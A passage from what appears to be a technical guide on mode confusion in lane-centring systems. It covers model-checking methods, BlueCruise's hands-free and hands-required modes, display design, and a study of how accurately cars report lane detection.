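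The system should use its inferences about the driver to adjust warnings and permissions before it uses them to adjust steering. Driver monitoring can trigger a warning earlier or withhold the hands-free mode, and a mistake there only annoys the driver. It should not block a deliberate manoeuvre or abruptly return steering to a driver it has just classed as distracted, who is the least likely to notice.

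The system should learn only small adjustments, such as a slightly different position in the lane, and the driver should be able to inspect and reset them. It should not learn when to warn or when to disengage, because drivers can form reliable expectations about these points only if they stay fixed. An update that changes them therefore needs more scrutiny than one that makes the steering smoother.

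All of these limits have drawbacks. A system that waits for the driver's permission to resume will leave the driver steering by hand on stretches where it could have helped, and some drivers will find it fussy and switch it off. A team that relaxes a limit for these reasons should redo the break-even calculation with the extra mode changes.

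## Finding mode confusion in the design before it is driven

A team can look for mode confusion as soon as it has chosen the modes, long before it has a car to test. It needs two descriptions, one of what the system does and a simpler one of what a driver is likely to think the system does. The team starts both in the same state, applies the same events to each, and looks for any sequence after which they differ on something that matters, such as whether the driver or the system is steering.

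People can look for mode confusion by hand in a system with three or four modes, and a computer can search larger systems. Both methods begin with a list of every mode and every transition, including who or what starts each transition.

### Who starts each transition

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies changes of control by whether the change is required, who initiates it, and who is in control afterwards. This gives six types, shown here with examples from lane centring.

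| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Required? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | No | The driver switches the system off to enjoy a winding road |
| Driver | Driver | Yes | The driver sees the car following the wrong line and takes over |
| Driver | Automation | No | The driver switches the system on when joining a motorway |
| Driver | Automation | Yes | A driver who suddenly feels faint switches the system on |
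| Automation | Driver | Not specified | The markings fade and the system drops into standby |
| Automation | Automation | Not specified | The markings return and the system starts steering again |

Lu and colleagues describe what the driver and car are doing at a given moment, regardless of what they are supposed to be doing. When the car is steering and controlling its speed, they distinguish the driving state in which the driver watches the road constantly from the one in which the driver watches only some of the time, though the dashboard may look the same in both.

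### BlueCruise's two modes

Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. The conditions below apply to the 2022 Mustang Mach-E and come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Any type, if the lane is wide enough and not too sharply curved | "Blue Zones", which are mapped motorways that meet Ford's criteria |
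| What the car monitors | Gaze and steering force | Gaze |
| Maximum cruise speed | 113 mph (182 km/h) | 80 mph (129 km/h) |
| Warning for hands off the wheel | On the display, after 15 seconds without steering force | None |

To start either mode, the driver must look at the road and apply some force to the wheel, and the car must be centred between visible markings. In hands-free mode, the driver can then let go of the wheel or steer within the lane without switching the system off.

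If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, perhaps to overtake, the car switches to hands-required mode. Lu and colleagues' classification does not count this as a control transition, because the car steers both before and after it. But the driver now has to hold the wheel, so a useful list also needs a column for what the driver must do in each mode. It is also unclear whether the driver or the car started the change, since the driver pressed the accelerator but only meant to go faster.

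Ford's data from a trip in San Antonio in February 2024 show such changes in ordinary use. The trip ended in a fatal crash, which the NTSB attributed mainly to distraction and overreliance. In one dataset, which covers about ten minutes and stops five and a half minutes before the crash, BlueCruise went from hands-free to hands-required mode twice. Each time, the display showed an instruction to keep hands on the wheel, and the car sensed steering force within 2 seconds.

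The quick response is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the driver knew which mode the car was in. A person can obey a message to hold the wheel without knowing why it appeared, or may already have had a hand there. A second dataset from the trip also records mode changes, but not whether the driver or the system started them. Investigators need that information to study mode confusion, so designers should make sure the car records it.

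### Running two models side by side

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed how a computer can compare the two descriptions in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002). In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified model can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Rushby applied it to an incident in a simulator of the MD-88 airliner.

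The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that would level the aircraft off there. Near the target, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode and so disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with altitude capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. In fact altitude capture had armed and then disarmed automatically, and the only sign was that a label had disappeared from a display.

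Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for how the aircraft was climbing and one for whether altitude capture was armed. A third variable stood for the pilot's belief about whether the aircraft would stop at the set altitude. The rule required this belief to be true exactly when altitude capture was armed or the aircraft was levelling off. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had proposed, and the program found two more problems, one after the other.

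| Version of the autopilot | Sequence that breaks the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, approach the altitude, select a vertical speed | The pilot expects the aircraft to stop, but it keeps climbing |
| Capture stays armed until the aircraft starts to hold an altitude | Arm capture, select altitude hold | The pilot thinks capture is armed, but it is not |
| Selecting altitude hold no longer disarms capture | Arm capture, approach the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot thinks capture is off, but the aircraft still levels off |
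| The capture button has no effect during levelling-off | None | The two descriptions agree in all 7 states |

Rushby did not know whether this description matched the real autopilot, and chose the last repair mainly because it was simple. The general lesson is to repeat the whole check after every repair, which is quick when each run takes less than a second. Simulator trials with test pilots are more realistic than a model that represents a pilot's belief as one variable, but the pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

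Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random. In this version, a light showed whether altitude capture was armed, and the pilot read it before every action. The program found no errors, but Rushby had changed the rule so that the pilot's belief had to match the autopilot only after the pilot acted. That is too lenient for lane centring, because a wrong belief is most dangerous when the markings fade and the car stops steering without any action by the driver. A lane-keeping team should apply the rule after the system's own transitions too.

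### What counts as a disagreement

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also compare the machine with the user's model, but describe the two separately before combining them. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) summarises their method as a search for "error", "blocking" and "augmenting" states. In an error state, the user is wrong about the machine's current condition. In a blocking state, the user's model lacks a transition that the machine can make, as with a BlueCruise driver who doesn't know that accelerating past 80 mph ends hands-free mode. In an augmenting state, the user expects a transition that the machine will not make, as when a driver tries to start hands-free mode outside a Blue Zone.

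Degani and Heymann have also proposed an algorithm that generates an interface, and the matching content for the user manual, from a description of the machine. A team that uses it starts from what drivers need to know and doesn't first have to guess what they believe.

Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, thought that the literature still lacked a precise definition of mode confusion. Theirs uses sequences of events. A trace is a sequence that can occur, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. The user is free from mode confusion when both of these hold:

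traces(perceived system) ⊆ traces(expected system)

failures(perceived system) ⊆ failures(expected system)

In words, the system does nothing that the user's model rules out, and never fails to do what the model requires. "Perceived" means that the comparison uses only what reaches the user's senses. The comparison also leaves out anything in the system or the model that doesn't affect safety.

Other researchers who use model checkers have a stricter definition, which requires the two descriptions to match exactly. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, a driver who knows that the steering may or may not resume after a junction is not confused, whichever happens. But that driver has more possibilities to keep track of, so Bredereke and Lankenau still recommend making the system's behaviour predictable.

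They define a mode by what the system may do next, regardless of what the display shows, which makes it easier to spot modes that have no icon. BlueCruise appears to have one. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), to avoid false alarms and sudden needless braking. Below that speed, the system may respond if the sensor detection is reliable enough. The NTSB found that the owner's manual does not mention this limit. A driver who sets the cruise speed to 70 mph instead of 60 therefore gets different behaviour towards a stopped car, even though Ford's list of modes for customers shows no change.

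Bredereke and Lankenau trace mode confusion to four causes. The user may have learned the system's behaviour wrongly, left out something important when simplifying it, failed to notice an event, or lost track while applying a correct mental model.

The researchers tested their approach on Rolland, an electric wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. Lankenau, who had used it extensively, supplied the user's model. While writing down what a user can perceive, the researchers realised that Rolland might seem to brake for no reason when an obstacle was behind the user's head. A light showing that obstacle avoidance was active would solve this. Model checking also showed that Lankenau wrongly believed the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped. This mattered because a user who wants to get round a nearby obstacle may need to turn the wheels before moving off.

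The researchers resolved the second problem by correcting Lankenau's belief. A carmaker cannot so easily correct the beliefs of hundreds of thousands of drivers, many of whom will never read the manual, so it will usually have to change the car. Rolland's designers had handled another problem by changing the machine. They expected users not to notice when the wheelchair began to avoid an obstacle, so they made it return to its original heading afterwards.

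### Design features that invite confusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues look for causes of mode confusion in the design itself. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman, Leveson and others, criticises designers for concentrating on how software turns inputs into outputs. Leveson's group has identified six kinds of feature that can cause mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau list them, and each has a likely counterpart in lane-keeping.

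| Feature | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same green icon appears in two modes |
| Inconsistent behaviour | A small correction switches the system off on some roads but not on others |
| Indirect mode transition | The system drops into standby when the markings fade |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | An icon turns grey without a sound |
| Limit on the operator's authority | The system resists a lane change because it has classed the driver as distracted |
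| Unintended side effect | Accelerating to overtake ends hands-free mode |

A team can go through this list in an afternoon, without special software or a model of the driver. But they will only find suspicious features, while a model checker finds the sequence of events that leads to trouble. Every lane-centring system has indirect transitions, so flagging them doesn't show which ones to fix.

In the MD-88 incident, Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the altitude problem by examining a formal description by hand, and had proposed the repair that Rushby tested. They warned that the repair might conflict with other goals, but did not report the specific problem with altitude hold that Rushby's program found. It makes sense to use the list first, while the design is still easy to change, and then run the full comparison on what remains.

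*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader hazard analysis to the problem. The analysis examines how people, software and organisations interact, so it can include causes outside the mode logic, such as a company's safety culture.

### A worked example

A hypothetical car has lane centring and adaptive cruise control. In active mode the car steers and controls its speed. In standby the driver steers while the car still controls its speed, and when the system is off the driver does both. A pull on the wheel of more than 3 newton-metres (Nm), roughly what a 1.6 kg weight hanging from the rim would exert, puts the system into standby.

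| Current mode | Event | Who starts the change | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | The driver presses the button | Driver | Active |
| Active | The driver presses the button or brakes | Driver | Off |
| Active | The driver steers with more than 3 Nm | Driver, perhaps without meaning to | Standby |
| Standby | The car stays centred between clear lines for 3 seconds | System | Active |
| Standby | The driver presses the button or brakes | Driver | Off |

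Now suppose drivers think the system is either on, with the car doing everything, or off, with the driver doing everything. They know that the button switches between the two and that braking turns the system off, but they also need some belief about what firm steering does. Ana thinks it leaves the system on, and Ben thinks it turns the system off, as braking does.

| Event | Actual mode | Ana believes | Ben believes |
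|---|---|---|---|
| The driver presses the button | Active | On | On |
| The driver steers firmly round a pothole | Standby | On: wrong about steering | Off: wrong about speed |
| The car stays centred for 3 seconds | Active | On | Off: wrong about both |
| The driver presses the button | Off | Off | On: wrong about both |

Ben's last step is the most dangerous because he means to turn the system on but turns it off instead, and then expects the car to steer. On a well-marked road, Ana's steering assistance comes back after 3 seconds, which reinforces her mistaken belief. On a road with one worn line, it doesn't come back, and she may not notice until the next bend.

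Neither "on" nor "off" describes standby, in which the driver steers and the car controls the speed, so a different belief about firm steering would not help. The team can either remove standby or help drivers learn it. If the team removed it and firm steering turned everything off, Ben would always be right, but the car would start to slow down whenever its driver swerved round a pothole, possibly with a lorry close behind.

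Suppose the team keeps standby and makes it noticeable with a tone and a message to steer. The team also removes the automatic return to active mode, so the driver has to press the button to make the car steer again. In the second check, the team finds a new problem. A driver who has learned all three modes may still think the button turns off anything that is running. If this driver switches the system on, steers firmly and presses the button to turn off the cruise control, the car starts steering again.

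Separate "on" and "off" buttons solve this. The repaired system is small enough to check every combination of mode and event.

| Current mode | "On" button | "Off" button or brake | Steering above 3 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Active | Off | Off |
| Active | Active | Off | Standby |
| Standby | Active | Off | Standby |

A driver who knows the three modes and hears the tone now predicts all nine results correctly. Ben still misjudges standby, but pressing "on" does what he expects. Ana is worse off if she misses the tone, because the steering no longer returns after 3 seconds. The repair therefore depends on drivers noticing and understanding the tone and the message.

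### A threshold that varies with the driver

The team might now make the threshold depend on driver monitoring, keeping it at 3 Nm for a driver classed as attentive and raising it to 5 Nm for one classed as distracted, to filter out accidental pulls.

| Driver's pull | Classed as attentive | Classed as distracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Nm | Stays active | Stays active |
| 4 Nm | Goes to standby | Stays active |
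| 6 Nm | Goes to standby | Goes to standby |

A pull of 4 Nm now has two possible outcomes, and the driver cannot predict which without knowing how the car has classed them. On a straight road, the car may run straight ahead after either outcome, so a driver who misses the tone cannot tell which one occurred until the next bend. In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, active mode has split into two modes that look the same.

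Their general remedy for hidden choices is to add a signal showing which choice the software has made. But a distracted driver would probably miss the signal, so it is simpler to fix the threshold at 3 Nm and use driver monitoring only for warnings.

A model checker can search a specification for events with more than one outcome. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 23 transitions that violated determinism. Three major ambiguities caused all 23, so a few corrections to a specification may remove many faults. They also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for interface ambiguities, which arise when a system does not make its internal state clear to the driver.

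### Behaviour that the software learns

These methods need a complete list of modes and transitions, which is hard to write when behaviour is learned. Nobody can list how a neural network will respond to every possible stretch of worn paint. If the software keeps learning after sale, the car may no longer match the description that the team checked.

The team can still check the rest of the system by assuming that the learned part might do anything its limits allow. In the worked example, "lane lost" becomes an event that can happen at any moment in active mode and puts the system into standby. The team then only has to check that the tone sounds every time and that a driver who hears it will know what to do, without predicting when the network will lose the lane.

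Rushby explains that such a loose description is useful because it allows everything the real system can do and more. If no sequence in it leads to a forbidden state, no sequence in the real system does either. This reasoning can show that something will never happen, but not that something will eventually happen, such as the steering coming back. A loose description can also produce false alarms, which the team then has to rule out by adding detail.

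Suppose the software learns its steering threshold from each driver, but ordinary program code keeps the value between 2.5 and 3.5 Nm. A pull of 3 Nm may or may not put the system into standby, and the check will report this. But whatever the software has learned, a pull above 3.5 Nm always puts the system into standby and a pull below 2.5 Nm never does. The driver can rely on a firm pull as long as learning cannot change the limits.

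In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) dealt similarly with gaps in their knowledge of drivers. They modelled a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control and tired drivers, but had no data on how time at the wheel and difficult terrain combine to produce fatigue. They wrote several candidate formulas and had the program try them all. If the vehicles keep a safe distance under every formula, the result holds whichever one is right, provided the correct formula is among the candidates. The program also checks only a limited number of steps.

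None of this shows whether the network will pick the right line, how often it will lose the lane, or whether a driver will notice a gradual change. Those questions need measurements on roads and tests with people.

### The driver's model is an assumption

One objection to this procedure is that the team invents the driver's model. Drivers differ, they learn and forget, and what they say in an interview may not match what they do at the wheel. Shaikh and Krishnan say that they do not validate their model of the driver and that it documents their assumptions. Bredereke and Lankenau assume in their definition of mode confusion that the user's safety-related model stays stable, although they accept that mental models change.

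Rushby replies that the aim is to find error-prone designs, which doesn't require knowing what any particular operator thinks. A plausible mental model is enough, and it can come from human factors specialists or training materials. For a car, the team could use the owner's manual, the salesperson's two-minute explanation, and the rules of a rival brand the driver may have owned before. Bredereke and Lankenau add that a confusion found with even an imperfect model may also happen to other people.

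The reply is convincing when a design fails. Ana and Ben hold opposite beliefs about firm steering, but the original car misleads both, so the team can change the design without finding out which belief is more common. Rushby also suggests looking for the simplest model that can keep track of the system. If even that model needs many states, the system is probably too complicated to supervise reliably, whatever drivers believe.

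A design that passes the check is harder to judge than one that fails. After searching about 100,000 states, the Bremen researchers proved that Rolland had no further mode confusions, but the proof held only while Lankenau kept his corrected mental model. The method also does not account for how hard it is to remember the right model or to pay attention at the right moment. A team can reject a design because it fails this check, but before accepting one that passes, it has to find out what drivers believe about the system.

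## Showing the driver the mode and the system's limits

A design that passes every logical check can still fail to inform the driver. The driver may be looking away from the dashboard or may misread the icon, and sometimes the icon itself is wrong.

### What a display has to convey

A display should show more than the name of the mode. According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a set of design guidelines, it should also show what the system is trying to do in that mode, how it responds to inputs, and what would make it change to another mode. The current mode should always be visible, and the user should get clear notice when it changes.

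| What the driver needs to know | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The current mode | "Lane centring on" | The driver waits for the car to steer while it is in standby |
| What the mode demands | "Hold the wheel" | The driver lets go in hands-required mode |
| What the system detects | A drawing of the lane with one line missing | The driver relies on steering that is about to stop |
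| What is about to change | "Steering ends in 400 m" | The driver learns of the change halfway round a bend |

Simulator researchers have tried displays that cover most of this list. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a tablet showed the type of road, the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, whether automated driving was available, and whether the car's awareness of its surroundings was excellent, medium or poor. A rating like "medium" is hard to use in partial automation because the driver must supervise constantly at any rating. A message such as "Steering may stop" would tell the driver what to prepare for.

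### Icons, colour, sound and touch

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviews 103 papers, of which 42 are on cars, 45 on aircraft and 16 on robots. Designers in all three fields mostly show the mode with words and symbols on a screen, and many add colour, flashing or sound for urgent changes. The reviewers found no common vocabulary for the modes.

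| Channel | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Can state the driver's duty exactly | The driver has to look and read |
| Icons | Quick to recognise once learned | The driver has to look, and to have learned them |
| Colour | Noticeable at the edge of vision | Its meaning differs between makes and cultures |
| Sound | Reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere | Soon annoying, and easily lost in noise |
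| Vibration | Leaves the eyes free for the road | Imprecise, and useless in the wheel if the driver's hands are off it |
| Steering feel | Present for as long as the system is pushing | Too weak to feel when the car is already on its path |

No channel did well on its own in the review. Pilots rejected sound as the main way of announcing modes. People found vibration effective but irritating, and in one driving study, feedback through the steering wheel made drivers' responses worse. In another driving study, even a sound combined with a symbol on the instrument panel did not convey the mode well enough. The number of modes in aircraft has grown to as many as 20, but pilots typically still see a three- or four-letter code and have to remember what it means for the flight.

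Most of this evidence comes from simulators and laboratories. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

The best reason to combine channels is that a distracted driver's eyes are already busy. In *Adaptive automation*, an experiment in which the car switched its automation on and off while drivers changed a CD, a status bar in the middle of the dashboard showed whether the automation was on. The researchers acknowledged that drivers would have had difficulty keeping track of this, because they had to look at both the CD and the bar. Colour may help a little. An editorial, *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, describes an experiment by el Jouhri and colleagues in which drivers took over faster with a colour-themed display than with a plain one. Users also found the colour-themed display more trustworthy,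 which is an advantage only if the extra trust is justified.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested most of these channels together. Forty drivers used partial automation in a simulator over three weeks. One group had a basic display of the system's state. The other also saw a cloud that turned yellow as the system approached a limit and red when the limit was close, with a short message such as an instruction to slow to 85 km/h for a sharp bend. When the automated steering stopped, this group heard two descending notes and felt three jerks in the wheel. The automated steering later resumed by itself.

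The table gives the average distance from the lane centre after the steering stopped, in the first and last drives.

| Situation | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 0.81 m, then 0.65 m | 1.12 m, then 0.64 m |
| Missing markings | 1.36 m, then 1.14 m | 1.48 m, then 1.01 m |
| Fog | 0.43 m, then 0.43 m | 0.30 m, then 0.29 m |

The fuller display made a statistically significant difference only in fog. Both groups improved with practice in bends and on unmarked stretches. Monsaingeon and colleagues conclude that the fuller display improved drivers' knowledge of the automation, but that this knowledge did not necessarily improve their driving. That is plausible, since a driver who knows the steering has stopped still has to judge how far to turn the wheel. The experiment cannot show whether the cloud, the notes or the jerks helped in fog, because the same drivers had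 all three.

### What drivers learn from the steering

The steering also gives drivers an impression of the system, whether the designer intended it or not. Sullivan and Flannagan, in *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, studied this with 32 drivers, who each took five weekly drives of about an hour and a half on a divided highway. Half drove a car with lane centring and half drove one with lane departure prevention. Both cars also had adaptive cruise control. The drivers received extracts from the owner's manual, and after each drive they rated the systems' suitability for various conditions on a five-point scale.

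Drivers with lane centring rated their steering system 1.2 points more suitable for curvy roads. They may well have been right, because lane centring steers continuously. But they also rated it more suitable for roads with potholes and debris, which neither system could respond to. They even rated their cruise control 0.83 points more suitable around stopped vehicles, although the two cars' cruise controls were similar.

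Sullivan and Flannagan suggest that frequent, noticeable steering raises drivers' confidence in everything the car does. The experiment cannot establish this, because the cars differed in more than their steering. The lane-centring car was a compact costing about $21,000, and the other was a mid-sized car costing about $30,000. With only 32 drivers, a general preference for one car could also have affected the ratings.

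Over the five drives, drivers lost some of their misplaced confidence in lane-keeping, becoming less inclined to think it suitable for construction zones, potholes, debris, and roads with cyclists and pedestrians. But they still believed, contrary to both manuals, that the cruise control could detect vehicles of every size (average agreement 4.5 out of 5). Drivers can't feel what the sensors have missed the way they can feel the car steering, so the display has to show the system's limits.

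### BlueCruise's instrument panel

Ford distinguishes BlueCruise's two modes mainly by colour. According to Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026), the instrument panel turns blue in hands-free mode and shows a hands-free icon and a text message. The NTSB also shows a different icon for each mode. If the camera loses the lane lines, the panel shows "RESUME CONTROL" and the car sounds tones. This is a good message because it states what the driver must do, but Ford gives no figures for how much notice the driver gets.

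A driver who misses the instruction to hold the wheel when hands-free mode ends then has a weaker cue, the absence of the hands-free icon. Ford tells drivers that this absence means they are in hands-on mode. The MD-88 crew missed a similar cue when a label disappeared from their display.

The text can be ambiguous too. In June 2022 Ford issued a service message, *SSM 50831 2021 2022 model year vehicles with BlueCruise*, which owners copied to a forum. Ford explained that the panel might also display "BlueCruise On" during hands-on driving, on a background that was not blue, and that this was normal. Drivers of those cars could not tell from the words alone whether it was safe to let go. Ford has since released several new versions of the software.

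Ford adds to the difficulty by describing BlueCruise's hands-on mode as "simply Adaptive Cruise Control", although that mode also steers. A driver who took the phrase literally would expect to do all the steering. This is the safer of the two possible mistakes, but the driver could still be surprised when the wheel moved.

Coltours vary by make. According to the manual for Ram's 2025 1500 pickup, a white steering-wheel icon means that the system is on but not steering. Green means that it is steering and the driver is attentive, and yellow and red warn of inattention. A separate green light appears only in hands-free mode. The steering-wheel icon's colour therefore depends on both whether the system is steering and whether the driver is attentive, and someone who drives both a Ford and a Ram has to learn two colour codes.

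### How well the displayed status matches the road

A clear display helps little if the information on it is wrong. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined what 13 production car models displayed to the driver about whether they detected the lane. The data came from 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda cars. The paper's method, CANDID-LKA, compares this displayed status with two other signals.

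| Signal | Where it comes from | When it counts as a sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed status | The car's data network | The status is "not detected" |
| Perception confidence | A separate windscreen camera running other lane-detection software | The software's confidence is below 0.5 |
| Driver's steering | The car's data network | The driver steers unusually hard within 3 seconds, above the 95th percentile for that car |

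Any of these signals can be wrong, and nobody had labelled each second with the true condition of the lane markings. Yang and colleagues therefore used a latent-class model, a method from medical testing that estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often they agree. The model assumes that each second is either degraded, meaning that the markings are hard to perceive, or not. The share of degraded seconds is π. Each signal *k* has a sensitivity Se, the chance that it shows trouble in a degraded second, and a specificity Sp, the chance that it shows no trouble in any other second. If *s* is 1 for a sign of trouble and 0 otherwise, the probability of a particular pattern of the three signals is:

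Pr(pattern) = π × ∏ₖ [Seₖ^sₖ × (1 − Seₖ)^(1 − sₖ)] + (1 − π) × ∏ₖ [(1 − Spₖ)^sₖ × Spₖ^(1 − sₖ)]

∏ means that the bracketed terms for the three signals are multiplied. The part of the sum that starts with π covers degraded seconds, and the rest covers all other seconds.

In one pattern, the status is "detected", the separate camera's confidence is low, and the driver does not steer hard. With the fitted values, the chance that a second is degraded and shows this pattern is 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71, or 0.039. The chance that a second is not degraded and shows the pattern is 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94, or 0.007. Under the model, the pattern should therefore occur in about 4.6% of all seconds, and about 85% of those seconds should be degraded. To fit the model, a program adjusts the values until the expected share of seconds with each pattern matches the recorded share as closely as possible.

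Three yes-or-no signals can form eight patterns. The patterns' shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model has exactly seven unknowns, which leaves no data to test its main assumption, that the signals make their errors independently. The two cameras may well fail together because they look at the same road. When Yang and colleagues assumed various amounts of such correlation, the estimated sensitivity of the displayed status fell from 0.47 to between 0.39 and 0.45, so the main estimate is probably slightly too high, which favors the carmakers.

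Degraded seconds made up 13% of the total. The status was "not detected" in only 47% of these seconds (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%), while the separate camera's confidence was low in 80%. Yang and colleagues also counted episodes in which this confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. In half of these episodes, the status never changed to "not detected". When it did change, it usually changed at once, so missing reports were a bigger problem than late ones.

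The makes differed considerably.

| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Seconds of driving | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| Sensitivity of the status | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Specificity of the status | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Low-confidence episodes with no report | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Seconds per hour with status "detected" but low confidence | 271 | 209 | 37 |

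Honda's figures suggest that more complete reporting is possible, but they come from one model, and the makes were driven on different routes. The signals also differ, since Toyota's cars send a display state and the Honda sends a probability, which the researchers counted as "not detected" below 0.5. They treated the separate camera's confidence the same way, which could explain some of the close agreement between the Honda and the camera.

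The status did not consistently follow the condition of the paint. On faded markings, the Hyundai and Honda cars showed "not detected" more often than on clear ones, but the Toyotas showed it less often, in 21% of seconds compared with 31%. This is possible because the share of time depends on how often the status is lost and how quickly it returns:

share of time "not detected" = loss rate ÷ (loss rate + recovery rate)

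Toyota's lane-keeping status dropped out about as often on faded markings as on clear ones, but it seemed to recover faster. A team that measures only the share of time the status is lost would miss such differences. Ten one-second outages and one ten-second outage add up to the same share, but the driver sees a flickering icon in the first case and loses steering assistance for a long stretch in the second.

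A disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the researchers could not see inside the carmakers' software and their estimate of degraded seconds closely follows the separate camera. If a Toyota shows "detected" while that camera's reading is uncertain, the Toyota's software may have found the lane. If it shows "not detected" on clear paint, the status may be correct because the software failed to find the lane. The study therefore measures how well the status matches the visibility of the markings, which is not quite the same as how accurately it shows what the car detects.

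### Why most "not detected" seconds are false alarms

The model's estimates imply that only about 30% of the seconds with a "not detected" status were degraded.

| | Degraded | Not degraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status "not detected" | 61 | 139 | 200 |
| Status "detected" | 69 | 731 | 800 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

With a prevalence of 0.13, 130 of the 1,000 seconds are degraded, and the status shows "not detected" in 47% of them, or 61. With a specificity of 0.84, it also wrongly shows "not detected" in 16% of the other 870 seconds, or 139. Of the 200 "not detected" seconds, 61 are therefore really degraded, which gives a positive predictive value of about 30%. False alarms outnumber correct reports because good seconds are much more common than degraded ones.

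A "detected" status is correct in 731 of 800 seconds, or 91%. The lane was good in 87% of all seconds, so seeing "detected" lowers the chance of a degraded lane only from 13% to about 9%.

The recordings come from a collection of deliberately difficult driving. Degraded seconds are rarer in ordinary driving, so the predictive value is lower. If only 2% of seconds were degraded and the status were just as accurate, about 9 of 166 "not detected" seconds would be correct, or 6%. Reporting every degraded second would increase this to only 11%, while raising the specificity to 0.98, as in the Honda, would increase it to about a third. A carmaker that wants drivers to take the icon seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first.

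### When the status stays "detected"

Yang and colleagues call a second "silent" when the status is "detected" but the separate camera's confidence is low. They inferred that the driver was in control in 78% of silent seconds because steering force over the next 3 seconds was above the car's median. Most of these drivers were steering through a sharp turn at low speed and hardly needed a warning.

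The other 22%, about 48 seconds per hour of driving, are more worrying because the driver was applying little force. Almost two-thirds of them were on straight road. Over the next 3 seconds, the standard deviation of the car's side-to-side position in the lane had a median of 12.2 cm, compared with 4.2 cm when both the status and the camera indicated a good view of the lane. Much of this gap reflects differences in speed, bends and car model. After adjusting for these, variation was still about 60% higher in silent seconds, a difference of 5.4 cm. The car also moved more than 50 cm sideways in 46% of these cases, compared with 6% when the signals agreed.

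The camera whose confidence was low also supplied the position measurements, so some of the extra movement may be measurement error. But Yang and colleagues point out that the difference was just as large in daylight and on clear markings, where the readings are most reliable. This group contained only 500 seconds of data, 55 of them on highways. The result is best read as an association that needs checking with precise satellite positioning.

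Drivers did not appear to respond to the icon either. They steered hard 1.65 times as often after "not detected" as after "detected", but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how sharply the road bent. Drivers seem to have been responding to the bends instead, which may be reasonable given how often the icon is wrong.

### Predicting the next change

Even an accurate status display shows only the automation's current state. With automation state estimation, the car continuously predicts how well its automation will cope with the road ahead, which can give the driver more notice.

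De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, built such a system into a Volvo XC90 with Level 2 automation. It divides the route into 10-metre segments and gives each a score from 0 to 5:

score = 5 × x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Each *x* describes one condition and runs from 0, which makes the automation unavailable, to 1, which has no effect. Light rain has a value of 0.83, roadworks 0.75 and a sharp bend 0.5. The system predicts that the automation will be available wherever the score reaches a threshold. The researchers defined three thresholds, from cautious to optimistic.

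| Condition, with everything else ideal | Score | Conservative (4.95) | Pragmatic (3.76) | Optimistic (1.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | Available | Available | Available |
| Light rain | 4.15 | Unavailable | Available | Available |
| Roadworks | 3.75 | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available |
| Sharp bend | 2.50 | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available |
| Centre line missing | 0 | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |

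Because the values are multiplied, minor problems can compound. Light rain or congested traffic alone leaves a score of 4.15, but together they reduce it to 3.44, below the pragmatic threshold.

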